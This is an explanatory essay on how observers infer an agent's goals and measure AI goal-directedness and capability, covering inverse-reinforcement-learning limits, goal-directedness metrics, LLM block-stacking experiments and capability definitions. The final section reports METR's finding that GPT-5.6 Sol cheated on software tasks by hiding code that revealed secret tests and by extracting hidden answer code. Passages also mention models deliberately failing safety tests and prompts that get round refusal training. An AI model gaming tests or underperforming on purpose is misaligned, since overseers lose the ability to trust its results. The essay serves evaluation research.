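The moves of a strong chess program take far less space to describe as "search for a win" than as a table, so simplicity can favour a short description of the whole agent. But simplicity doesn't show where the planner ends and the goal begins, because we can put that whole description inside the first recipe, with a planner that ignores its reward and searches for a win regardless. The goal is then part of the planner, and the total length has hardly changed.

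Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that for people the right pair is much more complex than these three, because it has to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the human planner would have to include such details. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. When researchers asked which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The claim that the right pair is more complex is a conjecture based on examples.

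The proof about the three recipes also requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which the recipes are short. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the correct pair, but they would have to know the correct pair first. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function.

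Critics have objected that this argument would make simplicity useless everywhere. We could reverse any theory in physics and add an instruction to reverse its predictions back, and nobody thinks this undermines physics. But a physicist uses the theory and the instruction together, so it makes no difference which version she has. With an agent, we need the reward function without the planner to satisfy its preferences, and the planner without the reward function to know its skill. The reversed description of an agent is also not noticeably longer, since a program that picks the smallest number can be as short as one that picks the largest.

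### Half-maximal regret

An observer might make a best guess at the agent's goal and act on it. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a limit on how safe that can be. They studied agents that receive faulty information about their rewards. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. The robot can't tell whether the reading is false and its owners want it to bake cakes, or the reading is correct and they want it to stand in the shower.

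Regret is how much less true reward an agent collects than it could have. Everitt and colleagues showed that if any reward function could be the true one and any kind of fault is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an agent that tries to serve someone whose planner it doesn't know.

Suppose a helper has watched the junction robot go left and now wants to carry it to the room it values. The helper can always reach either room, and the robot values one at 1 and the other at 0. If the helper chooses the red room with probability q, its expected regret is 1 − q if the robot values red and q if the robot values blue. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least 0.5. Always choosing the red room risks a regret of 1, while tossing a coin limits the worst-case expected regret to 0.5, the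 lowest possible.

The general proof works the same way. Everitt and colleagues match each possible reward function with a mirror image that would produce the same observations, and whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. So no amount of watching can guarantee a good result unless the helper also assumes something about the robot. The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that the helper will usually do badly. Everitt and colleagues found better results when they assumed, for example, that some situations are free of faults and that only a limited number of the others have them.

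### What we can add to the behaviour

We can rule out many pairs by making assumptions about the planner. Suppose an observer at the junction is 90% sure that the robot is a maximiser, and gives the minimiser 2% and each of the two devices 4%. If the observer considered the two goals equally likely beforehand, seeing one left turn would make them 94% sure that the robot values going left. An observer who gave the maximiser 2% and the minimiser 90% would be only 6% sure of this after seeing the same turn.

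Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they define what counts as approximately rational and can't come from observation alone. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, often assumes that an agent makes random errors and that worse actions are less likely. This works badly when errors are systematic. If a robot values the blue room but its map swaps the corridors, it will go left every time, and the observer will become increasingly certain that it values the red room.

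People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour. Those assumptions may be wrong for a machine even if they work well between people.

Even if an agent is fully rational, its behaviour doesn't always reveal its goal. In another example, Alice holds a very strong hand at poker. Bob can beat her only if he has one particular pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win money, and infer from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites, but calling is a sensible way to pursue either one, given the corresponding belief about Bob's hand.

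Another approach is to change the environment and see whether the behaviour changes. *Discovering Agents* describes agents as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. A rock might happen to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. If we swap the two rooms at the junction and tell the robot, a maximiser that values the red room will start going right, while a device that always goes left will not.

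This is good evidence against a fixed habit, but it assumes that the robot knows about the change. A robot that values the red room and hasn't noticed the change will also keep going left. The test also can't distinguish the maximiser from a minimiser for which the red room is worth −1, because both will adapt in the same way.

We can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs that Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code shows which goal she has, as long as the names in it mean what they appear to mean. A trained network has no such names, so researchers have to work out what its internal activity represents.

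Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for combining this kind of inspection with tests of behaviour. A model that fails consistently may lack the ability rather than the goal. And a system with goals its developers don't want might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when doing so helps it.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that inspecting an agent's internals will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, and that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might reliably find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese.

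The experiment is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. The classifier's only input was raw weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result may reflect the classifier's limitations. Arghal and colleagues examined a model's activity while it worked on a task and could find where it located the goal square. The mouse example is a better argument, because even a perfect reading of the mouse's brain would tell us only that it looks for yellow things. We would also have to know which yellow things its world contains.

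### Agents and devices

Some researchers accept that attributing goals involves interpretation and try to measure how well the interpretation works. They draw on Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system both as a device that maps inputs directly to outputs and as an agent that pursues a goal, then calculate how well each description predicts its behaviour.

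In a simplified version, a robot passes ten junctions. Signs at each junction show whether the red room is on the left or the right, which varies without a pattern. A device is a list that gives a turn for each junction, so there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible devices. An agent either always heads for the red room or always heads for the blue room, and never makes a mistake, so there are two possible agents. We give devices and agents a probability of one half each, and divide each half equally among the members of that group.

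Suppose the robot turns towards the red room all ten times. One device in 1,024 would have done this, and one agent in two. By Bayes' rule,

P(agent | behaviour) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/1,024) ≈ 0.998

If the robot had turned left all ten times, neither agent would fit, and we would conclude that it was a device. After only one junction, a left turn would fit half the devices and one of the two agents, so the probability that the robot is an agent would still be 0.5. We can't tell from one choice which description is better, but a goal that explains many choices soon becomes far more likely than a list.

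Orseau and colleagues tested the full method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move from what was in front of it and its own last move, which allows about 10^14 different rules. An agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. Both descriptions allowed for some randomness. The calculation gave these results:

| Path | Better description | How many times more likely |
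|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 |
| At random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

The method can recognise an agent that isn't very skilled. On one path, the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as necessary to reach the blue balloon, but it still looked like an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach. The results also depend on what the observer considers possible. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent description was much better than the device description if the observer included agents that could change goals, but worse if each agent had to keep one goal throughout.

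Something is an agent in this sense if describing it by a goal is shorter or better than describing it mechanically. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that can play well without searching ahead. The network's mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, and "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

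Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this method. Our simplified version assumed that agents never make mistakes, but Orseau and colleagues allow an agent's error rate to be anything from 0 to 1 and treat all rates as equally likely beforehand. When there are only two actions, an agent that always makes the wrong choice is a minimiser. At the ten junctions, their formula would therefore give equal probability to an agent that seeks the red room and never errs and to one that seeks the blue room and always errs. We could infer that the robot has a goal, but not which one. A grid with four directions usually has several wrong moves, so seeking one balloon no longer looks the same as failing to reach another.

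### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same idea but measures how far a system is organised around a stated utility function. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is high if we can predict the system's behaviour much better by assuming it is optimising that function than by guessing at random.

To test the hypothesis, they need to know what behaviour it predicts, and an agent may optimise well or badly. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume as little as possible about how it does so. For a single decision, these policies have the form

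π_β(a | s) = exp(β × EU(a, s)) / Σ exp(β × EU(a′, s))

where s is what the agent observes, EU(a, s) is the expected utility of action a, and the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β represents how strongly the agent favours better actions. When β is 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. When β is negative it favours worse actions.

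The calculation then has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function and work out the predicted policy for each value of β.
2. Find the β whose predictions best fit the actual behaviour, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability given to each action.
3. Subtract the score that random guessing would get, which is ln(1/n) if there are n actions.

MacDermott and colleagues use a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β predicts exactly that, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or about −0.50. Random guessing gets ln(0.5), about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. The same calculation works for other mice:

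| Behaviour | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always left | 0 |
| At random | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 |

The mouse that always goes left scores zero because the cheese is on its left only half the time. The mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as the one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give the cheese-avoiding mouse a negative score, but they keep the score unsigned for simplicity. From the unsigned score, we can tell that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse is skilled at avoiding cheese or perfectly incompetent at seeking it.

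The score also combines skill with motivation. The mouse that scores 0.19 may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not be very hungry. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues made policies choose more and more of their moves at random, and MEG fell towards zero. An evaluator who saw only the lower score couldn't tell whether the system had become less skilled or less motivated. Separating the two would require a method that first measures what a system can do, and then how much of that ability it uses.

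A second experiment made the goal easier by enlarging the target area. MEG for reaching the target fell as the target grew, even though each policy was optimal for its own target. Many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a policy is aiming at it. The researchers then searched a class of utility functions for the one that gave the highest MEG, which stayed high even for large targets. The policies were heading for the nearest target squares, so a utility function that valued only those squares explained them better.

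The measure is uninformative if the utility function may depend on the system's own actions, because every system that acts predictably then gets the maximum score, as in the old example of the robot that maximises "turning left". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only outcomes such as positions in a grid. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. Their method also requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations.

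### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such measurements can't be objective. They first remove the cheese from the grid. Every route is now equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They then replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, so its best behaviour is again indistinguishable from random behaviour.

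MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores zero for a utility function it can't affect, which covers both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in a grid without cheese, so everything in it is equally goal-directed towards cheese. This seems to be a limitation of the test rather than a contradiction in it. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of goals, and say that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals. A hungry mouse in a grid without cheese scores zero because nothing it does there can affect whether it gets cheese, so the score doesn't show whether it wants any.

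Their argument about the grain of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece. It may want to eat it now, to keep it for later, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can add a further condition to any description of a goal, and the behaviour we have seen may fit both versions.

Skill and goals are harder to tell apart when a second animal is involved. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the cheese. The first mouse sees the second walk away from it. The second mouse may be bluffing, or it may be bad at picking up the scent. The first mouse has to work out which, and so does any scientist watching them. Because each mouse's best move depends on its beliefs about the other, the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

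They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system alone. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents, but would accept the existing measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions.

In *The Veto Variable*, a paper about AI systems' incentives to weaken human control, Clark (2026) replies that measuring goal-directedness relative to candidate goals makes the interpretation explicit. Anyone who considers the same mouse, the same two moves and the same utility function will get a goal-directedness of 0.19. People can still disagree about which candidate goals to consider, but they can argue about an explicit list rather than unstated impressions.

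We can also settle some disputes about how finely to describe a goal by experiment. If all the cheese in the tests was yellow, "get cheese" and "get something yellow" receive the same score. We can distinguish them by offering the machine a yellow brick, then check the result with a white cheese. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, so the result holds only for the goals and conditions tested. This is a serious limit if the machine will later work in places where goals that the tests did not distinguish would lead to different behaviour.

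Clark accepts that the measure shows only that a system behaves as though it were maximising some function, not that the function is the system's own. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a related distinction between treating something as having goals to predict it and doing so to find out what it prefers. For prediction, we can use whichever planner and reward function fit best, even if we have separated the two incorrectly. But to estimate how well a machine would pursue a goal it doesn't yet have, we need to identify the planner separately from the reward function. Two planners that predict current behaviour equally well, each paired with its own reward function, may act in opposite ways if given the new goal.

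## Testing what a model could do if it tried

An evaluator rarely knows enough about a machine to write down its planner and its goal separately. She can still ask what it could do if it tried, as people often ask about each other. A student who hands in a blank algebra exam may know the subject well, so we wouldn't conclude that she can't do algebra until we had seen her try.

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* proposes that, roughly, a language model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it tried. Philosophers call this a conditional analysis, because it explains an ability by an if-then statement. The statement can be true of a model that never tries, just as a glass that stays on its shelf would still break if someone dropped it. A model could therefore get credit for a skill it doesn't use, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure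 gives no credit to an agent that ignores its reward.

### Why success is not enough

Harding and Sharadin think most researchers implicitly use a simpler definition that leaves out trying, on which a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds. The conditions include everything around the network itself, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each word from the model's probabilities. They matter because a model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and it would be odd to say that changing the prompt changed what the model is able to do.

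A model can succeed without having the ability, which is a problem for the simpler definition. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who separates Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He may get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be more battered. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using rules of thumb such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had memorised most of a dataset that researchers use to test reasoning about cause and effect.

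A model can also pass a test by luck. A program that picks every word at random will occasionally write a correct proof, but this doesn't mean it can do mathematics. Mandelkern describes a conflict between the intuition that someone can hit a bullseye only if hitting it is under her control and the intuition that anyone who has just hit one has shown that she can. Harding and Sharadin generally require reliability, but they accept that for something like hate speech, we may be worried if a model produces it in even one situation.

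### How a language model "tries"

Their full definition says that a model can do a task if, in some set of conditions, the following reliably holds: whenever aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output, the output succeeds. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience, and they don't claim that the model has intentions. To detect it they propose a test with two parts:

- The output changes when we change something that matters to the task.
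- The output stays the same when we change something that doesn't matter to it.

Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is trying to add, it should give a different answer when we change 23 to 24, and the same answer when we ask for "the sum of 23 and 34". Suppose instead that we had first told it to answer 57 whatever we asked. It would still answer 23 + 34 correctly, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wouldn't count as trying to add.

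Harding and Sharadin would evaluate a model by giving it many questions in several sets of conditions, discarding the outputs that weren't attempts, and measuring how often the rest succeed. The model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed in at least one set of conditions. For example, a model that attempts only 40 of 100 questions and gets 38 right has an ordinary score of 38%, but it succeeds in 95% of its attempts. The higher figure is better evidence if the model attempted a wide range of questions. If it attempted only the 40 easiest, we would know little about how it would do on the other 60.

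Separating attempts from successes also helps to explain what training and prompting do. Developers often train models on human ratings to make them refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, not how well it would do them. The training changes the network little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further training can undo it, and people can get around it with the right prompt. A prompt containing a few solved examples can get a model to attempt the right task, which in our example would raise the number of attempts above 40. A prompt asking the model to reason step by step makes success more likely when it does try, which would raise the success rate above 95%.

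So evaluators shouldn't always compare models under identical conditions. An example from the philosopher Simon Kittle makes the same point about people. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both would fail a test in silence, and playing either kind of music would favour one of them. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the prompt that suits it best, provided the model is still trying to do the task and isn't, say, copying an answer from the prompt.

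But their test can't always distinguish a mistake from a different aim. Suppose a model always answers with one more than the sum, so that it gives 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34. Its answers change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it passes both parts of the test. We would conclude that it tries to add and fails, but it may be adding correctly and aiming to give one more than the sum.

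We could reply that "giving one more than the sum" explains the answers better than "adding" does, so these answers weren't attempts at addition and we should discard them. But by the same reasoning, if a model fails to carry and answers 52 for 27 + 35, we could say it succeeded at adding each column separately. Any consistent error could be redescribed as success at some other task, so none would ever count as an error. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, here as a trade-off between what a model tries to do and how well it does it. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may also have to examine the model's internal workings.

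### The man who cannot take a red sweet

Philosophers have argued about conditional analyses of human ability for more than a century. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that a person can do something, in the sense that matters for free will, when she would do it if she chose to. Critics pointed out that we do some things without choosing to, and sometimes choose to do something we can do and still fail. Later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried", which assumes less about what happens in a person's mind before she acts. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the debate and concludes that philosophers were right to give up on conditional analyses.

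Trying to do something can also make an agent do it worse. A tennis professional who thinks too hard about her stroke may play it badly, and someone who dances well may become stiff and nervous when she tries to dance. Roderick Chisholm suggested a repair that lets the agent do one thing by trying to do another. The nervous dancer might dance if she tried only to listen to the music.

Keith Lehrer's objection was more damaging. In Kittle's version, someone offers Larry a bowl of red sweets. Larry has a pathological aversion to them and can't bring himself to try to take one. Nothing is wrong with his hands, so he would succeed if he tried. The if-then statement is therefore true, but Larry seems unable to take a red sweet.

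Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, in which developers train a language model so thoroughly that it never tries to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. We would probably say that the training had removed the ability, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. They think they could deal with this case, if necessary, by borrowing a requirement from Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan that whatever the agent would have to try is "practically available" to it. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model does the thing in question.

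Kittle rejects the original version of this idea. Mandelkern and his co-authors say that an action is typically available if the agent could reasonably decide in favour of it. But Larry may not know that he has a phobia, so he could think the matter over, decide in favour of a red sweet, and then find himself unable to reach for it.

Chisholm had earlier proposed a different extra condition, that nothing already guarantees the agent won't try. Kittle answers with the case of Kasumi, who doesn't know she is in a prize draw. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will phone to tell her she has won, in which case she would claim the prize. Nobody phones. It was possible that she would claim it, but claiming a prize she had never heard of wasn't in her power.

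Kittle thinks all such repairs fail for the same reason. In these analyses, trying to do something is just acting, described in a way that leaves open whether the action succeeds. An account of what someone can try to do would therefore already be an account of what she can do, and the if-then statement would add nothing. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) find that newer theories, which treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, share some of the problems of the conditional analysis.

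The charge of circularity has less force against Harding and Sharadin, because their two-part test can identify an attempt without first settling what the model can do. Larry's case is still a problem for them, and it shows how motivation gets back into the definition. Even in their thin sense, trying is a matter of motivation, because it determines what a model uses its abilities for. This does little harm in the basic version, where trying appears only in the "if" clause, so seldom trying makes a model harder to test but doesn't make it less able.

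If we add the requirement of availability and measure it by probability, a model's willingness becomes part of its ability. Suppose two models would write equally convincing phishing emails if they tried, but one tries half the time and the other tries once in a million runs, whatever the prompt. The second model then counts as less capable. This measure is sensible for a company that plans to release the model as it is, behind its own controls, but wrong for someone worried about thieves stealing the network and retraining it.

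Harding and Sharadin would treat the retrained network as a different model, but they add that if a little further training produces an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. They suggest measuring how hard the ability is to bring out by how much computation the training takes. An evaluator could then report separately what the model does when it tries, how often it tries, and how much computation it takes to make it try.

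### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

Harding and Sharadin's test sorts outputs into attempts and non-attempts, but effort comes in degrees. Suppose a model has to find the taller of two blocks with an unreliable ruler. If it measures each block once and picks the one with the higher reading, it has tried, but it could have tried harder by measuring them again.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure this. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they calculate it as

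GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance given the model's capabilities − random performance)

All three quantities are averages. Random performance is what a policy would achieve by choosing every action at random. The best performance is the highest that any policy could achieve with the model's level of the relevant capabilities. A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it performs at chance level. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated its abilities.

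Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, and each block is equally likely to be any height between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. A careless model can measure well enough to average 17.5 cm but builds towers that average 16.5 cm. A limited model measures less well, and 16.5 cm is the best average it can reach.

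Careless model: (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6

Limited model: (16.5 − 15) / (16.5 − 15) = 1

The towers are equally tall, so a measure based only on results, such as MEG, might not distinguish between the two models. The formula also works well for agents whose goals differ from the examiner's. A builder that always picks the two shortest blocks makes towers of 12.5 cm on average and scores −1. But if it reports the heights accurately in a separate test, it still gets credit for being able to reach 17.5 cm.

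### The block-stacking experiments

The formula depends on what a model could have achieved, which nobody can observe directly. Everitt and colleagues therefore chose tasks that divide naturally into subtasks. They tested each model on the subtasks separately, then estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every subtask as well as it had in isolation.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
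|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | The three above, and building |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

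The models worked entirely in text and could reason freely before each action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. In Plan and Execute, the researchers made the task harder by replacing an action with a random one 20% of the time. The model's update also had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

Measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, and the researchers told the models that repeated measurements would help. If one block is 9 cm tall and another 8.5 cm, a model that measures each once will get them in the wrong order about one time in three. If it measures each nine times and takes the averages, it will get them wrong about one time in nine.

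To estimate the best performance in Information Gathering, the researchers ran a simulation:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error that the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Pick the two blocks that now appear tallest, and record the true height of the tower they make.

They repeated this 10,000 times for each task and setting, and used similar simulations for the other tasks.

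Everitt and colleagues queried eight models in March and April 2025: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. They left out the occasional runs in which a smaller model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100.

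### What the models did

In Information Gathering, no model clearly made full use of its abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two used theirs fully. Models fell short mainly because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. Taking fewer measurements would have been reasonable if the models had still chosen the right blocks, but most of them didn't.

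In Cognitive Effort, several models scored as fully goal-directed. This task needs no measuring, and a model can simply state its answer.

The Plan and Execute task shows most clearly that goal-directedness differs from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high goal-directedness scores because they built towers as well within the larger task as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect when building was the only task, but they did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

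The problem with measuring recurred in the Combined task, where again no model clearly made full use of its abilities. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took none, and the towers it built were not the best available. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, however, the same model took ten measurements, eight of them on the two most promising blocks, and built the tallest possible tower.

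A model might also do worse in a larger task because it has more text to keep track of. To check this, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task on their own. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the drop, although it did seem to matter for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

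The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks and, apart from some of the Gemini models, in a similar order in two further tests. In one, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and the model could start again or give up. The other counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Everitt and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. That may be right, but every test involved stacking or measuring blocks, and the four main tasks share many subtasks. The researchers say that a proper test would need hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

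The researchers also tried to change how hard Gemini 2.0 Flash worked by telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". In Information Gathering, it did better when encouraged and worse when discouraged, especially with five blocks. The encouragement taught the model nothing about blocks, so it must have had some ability that it wasn't using. Even when encouraged, it performed far below the level they had predicted from its abilities.

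The results may not hold for current systems. The tests were about a year and a half old by late 2026, and the models were older still. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. The closest later work is the grid experiment by Arghal and colleagues, but it used a different model and method, so it isn't a replication of the block-stacking study. Arghal and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-20B the whole map partly because language models, including leading ones, did badly when they could see only part of a grid. The models would retrace their steps, for example, and it was hard to tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness. Showing the whole map made the results easier to interpret, but it removed the need to gather information, which is where Everitt and colleagues had found the clearest shortfall.

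### What else the score could mean

The method assumes that a model does its best on the subtasks, or at least comes closer to its best there than on the larger task. Everitt and colleagues find this plausible because subtasks are short, and they argue that the results support it, since the scores would have been 1 if models had held back equally on every task. If the gap from 1 is due to effort, it does show that models didn't hold back equally throughout. But they may still not have made a full effort on the subtasks, so their true abilities may be higher than the estimates and their true goal-directedness lower.

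The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together. Someone may be good at measuring blocks and at stacking them, but lose track when she has to do both. The researchers read the records and found that models nearly always had the right approach, though in every task except Information Gathering some needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. But carrying out the right approach also takes skills that no subtask tests, such as deciding when to stop measuring, remembering which readings belong to which block, and returning to an earlier step.

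The five-block example shows how these possibilities can produce the same scores.

| What the model is like | Limit estimated from subtasks | Tower built | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could reach 17.5 cm, but makes less effort in the full task | 17.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.6 |
| Does each part perfectly, but can't combine them well | 17.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 0.6 |
| Can't do better than 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1 |
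| Could reach 17.5 cm, but makes less effort throughout | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1 |

The check with a single long conversation doesn't distinguish the top two rows. The researchers led the model through the steps, which spared it the work of organising them. A model that was bad at organising would therefore have improved as much as one that was making too little effort. The gain from the encouraging prompt is better evidence of unused effort, but it made up only part of the missing performance. A model may also underperform deliberately in any of these tests.

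Finally, the score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring early may be serving those goals well. Everitt and colleagues compare this with people and animals, which always weigh a task against other aims such as saving energy. Arghal and colleagues saw something similar when they gave their model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. A low score may therefore mean that the assigned goal has little influence on the model's behaviour, or that something else has more.

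### When a model cheats

Everyone in the block-stacking study could agree on how tall a tower was, but evaluators often must also decide what counts as success, and the measured capability can depend heavily on that decision. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set contains over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR reports the result as a 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs.

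METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests for its final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed what the answer should be. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

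| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model and its attempts were the same in every row. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it considers its tasks reliable.

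If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how much work the model does within the rules, which depends on its willingness to follow them as well as its skill. This is useful to a customer who wants working software. If cheating counts as success, the score measures skill at getting tasks marked as complete by any means. Finding an exploit can take considerable ingenuity, but the tasks were meant to test a different skill.

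Excluding the cheating attempts comes closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which discards outputs that weren't aimed at the task. But a model's performance when it tries is hard to estimate if it rarely tries on the tasks that matter. This treatment was the least informative because it left METR with no data for several of the most useful long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

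The other two figures still give a rough range for what the model could have done without cheating. The lower figure counts every cheating attempt as a failure, which assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks if it had followed the rules. The higher figure counts them as successes, which assumes that it would have completed them all. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, but the range is too wide to be of much use.

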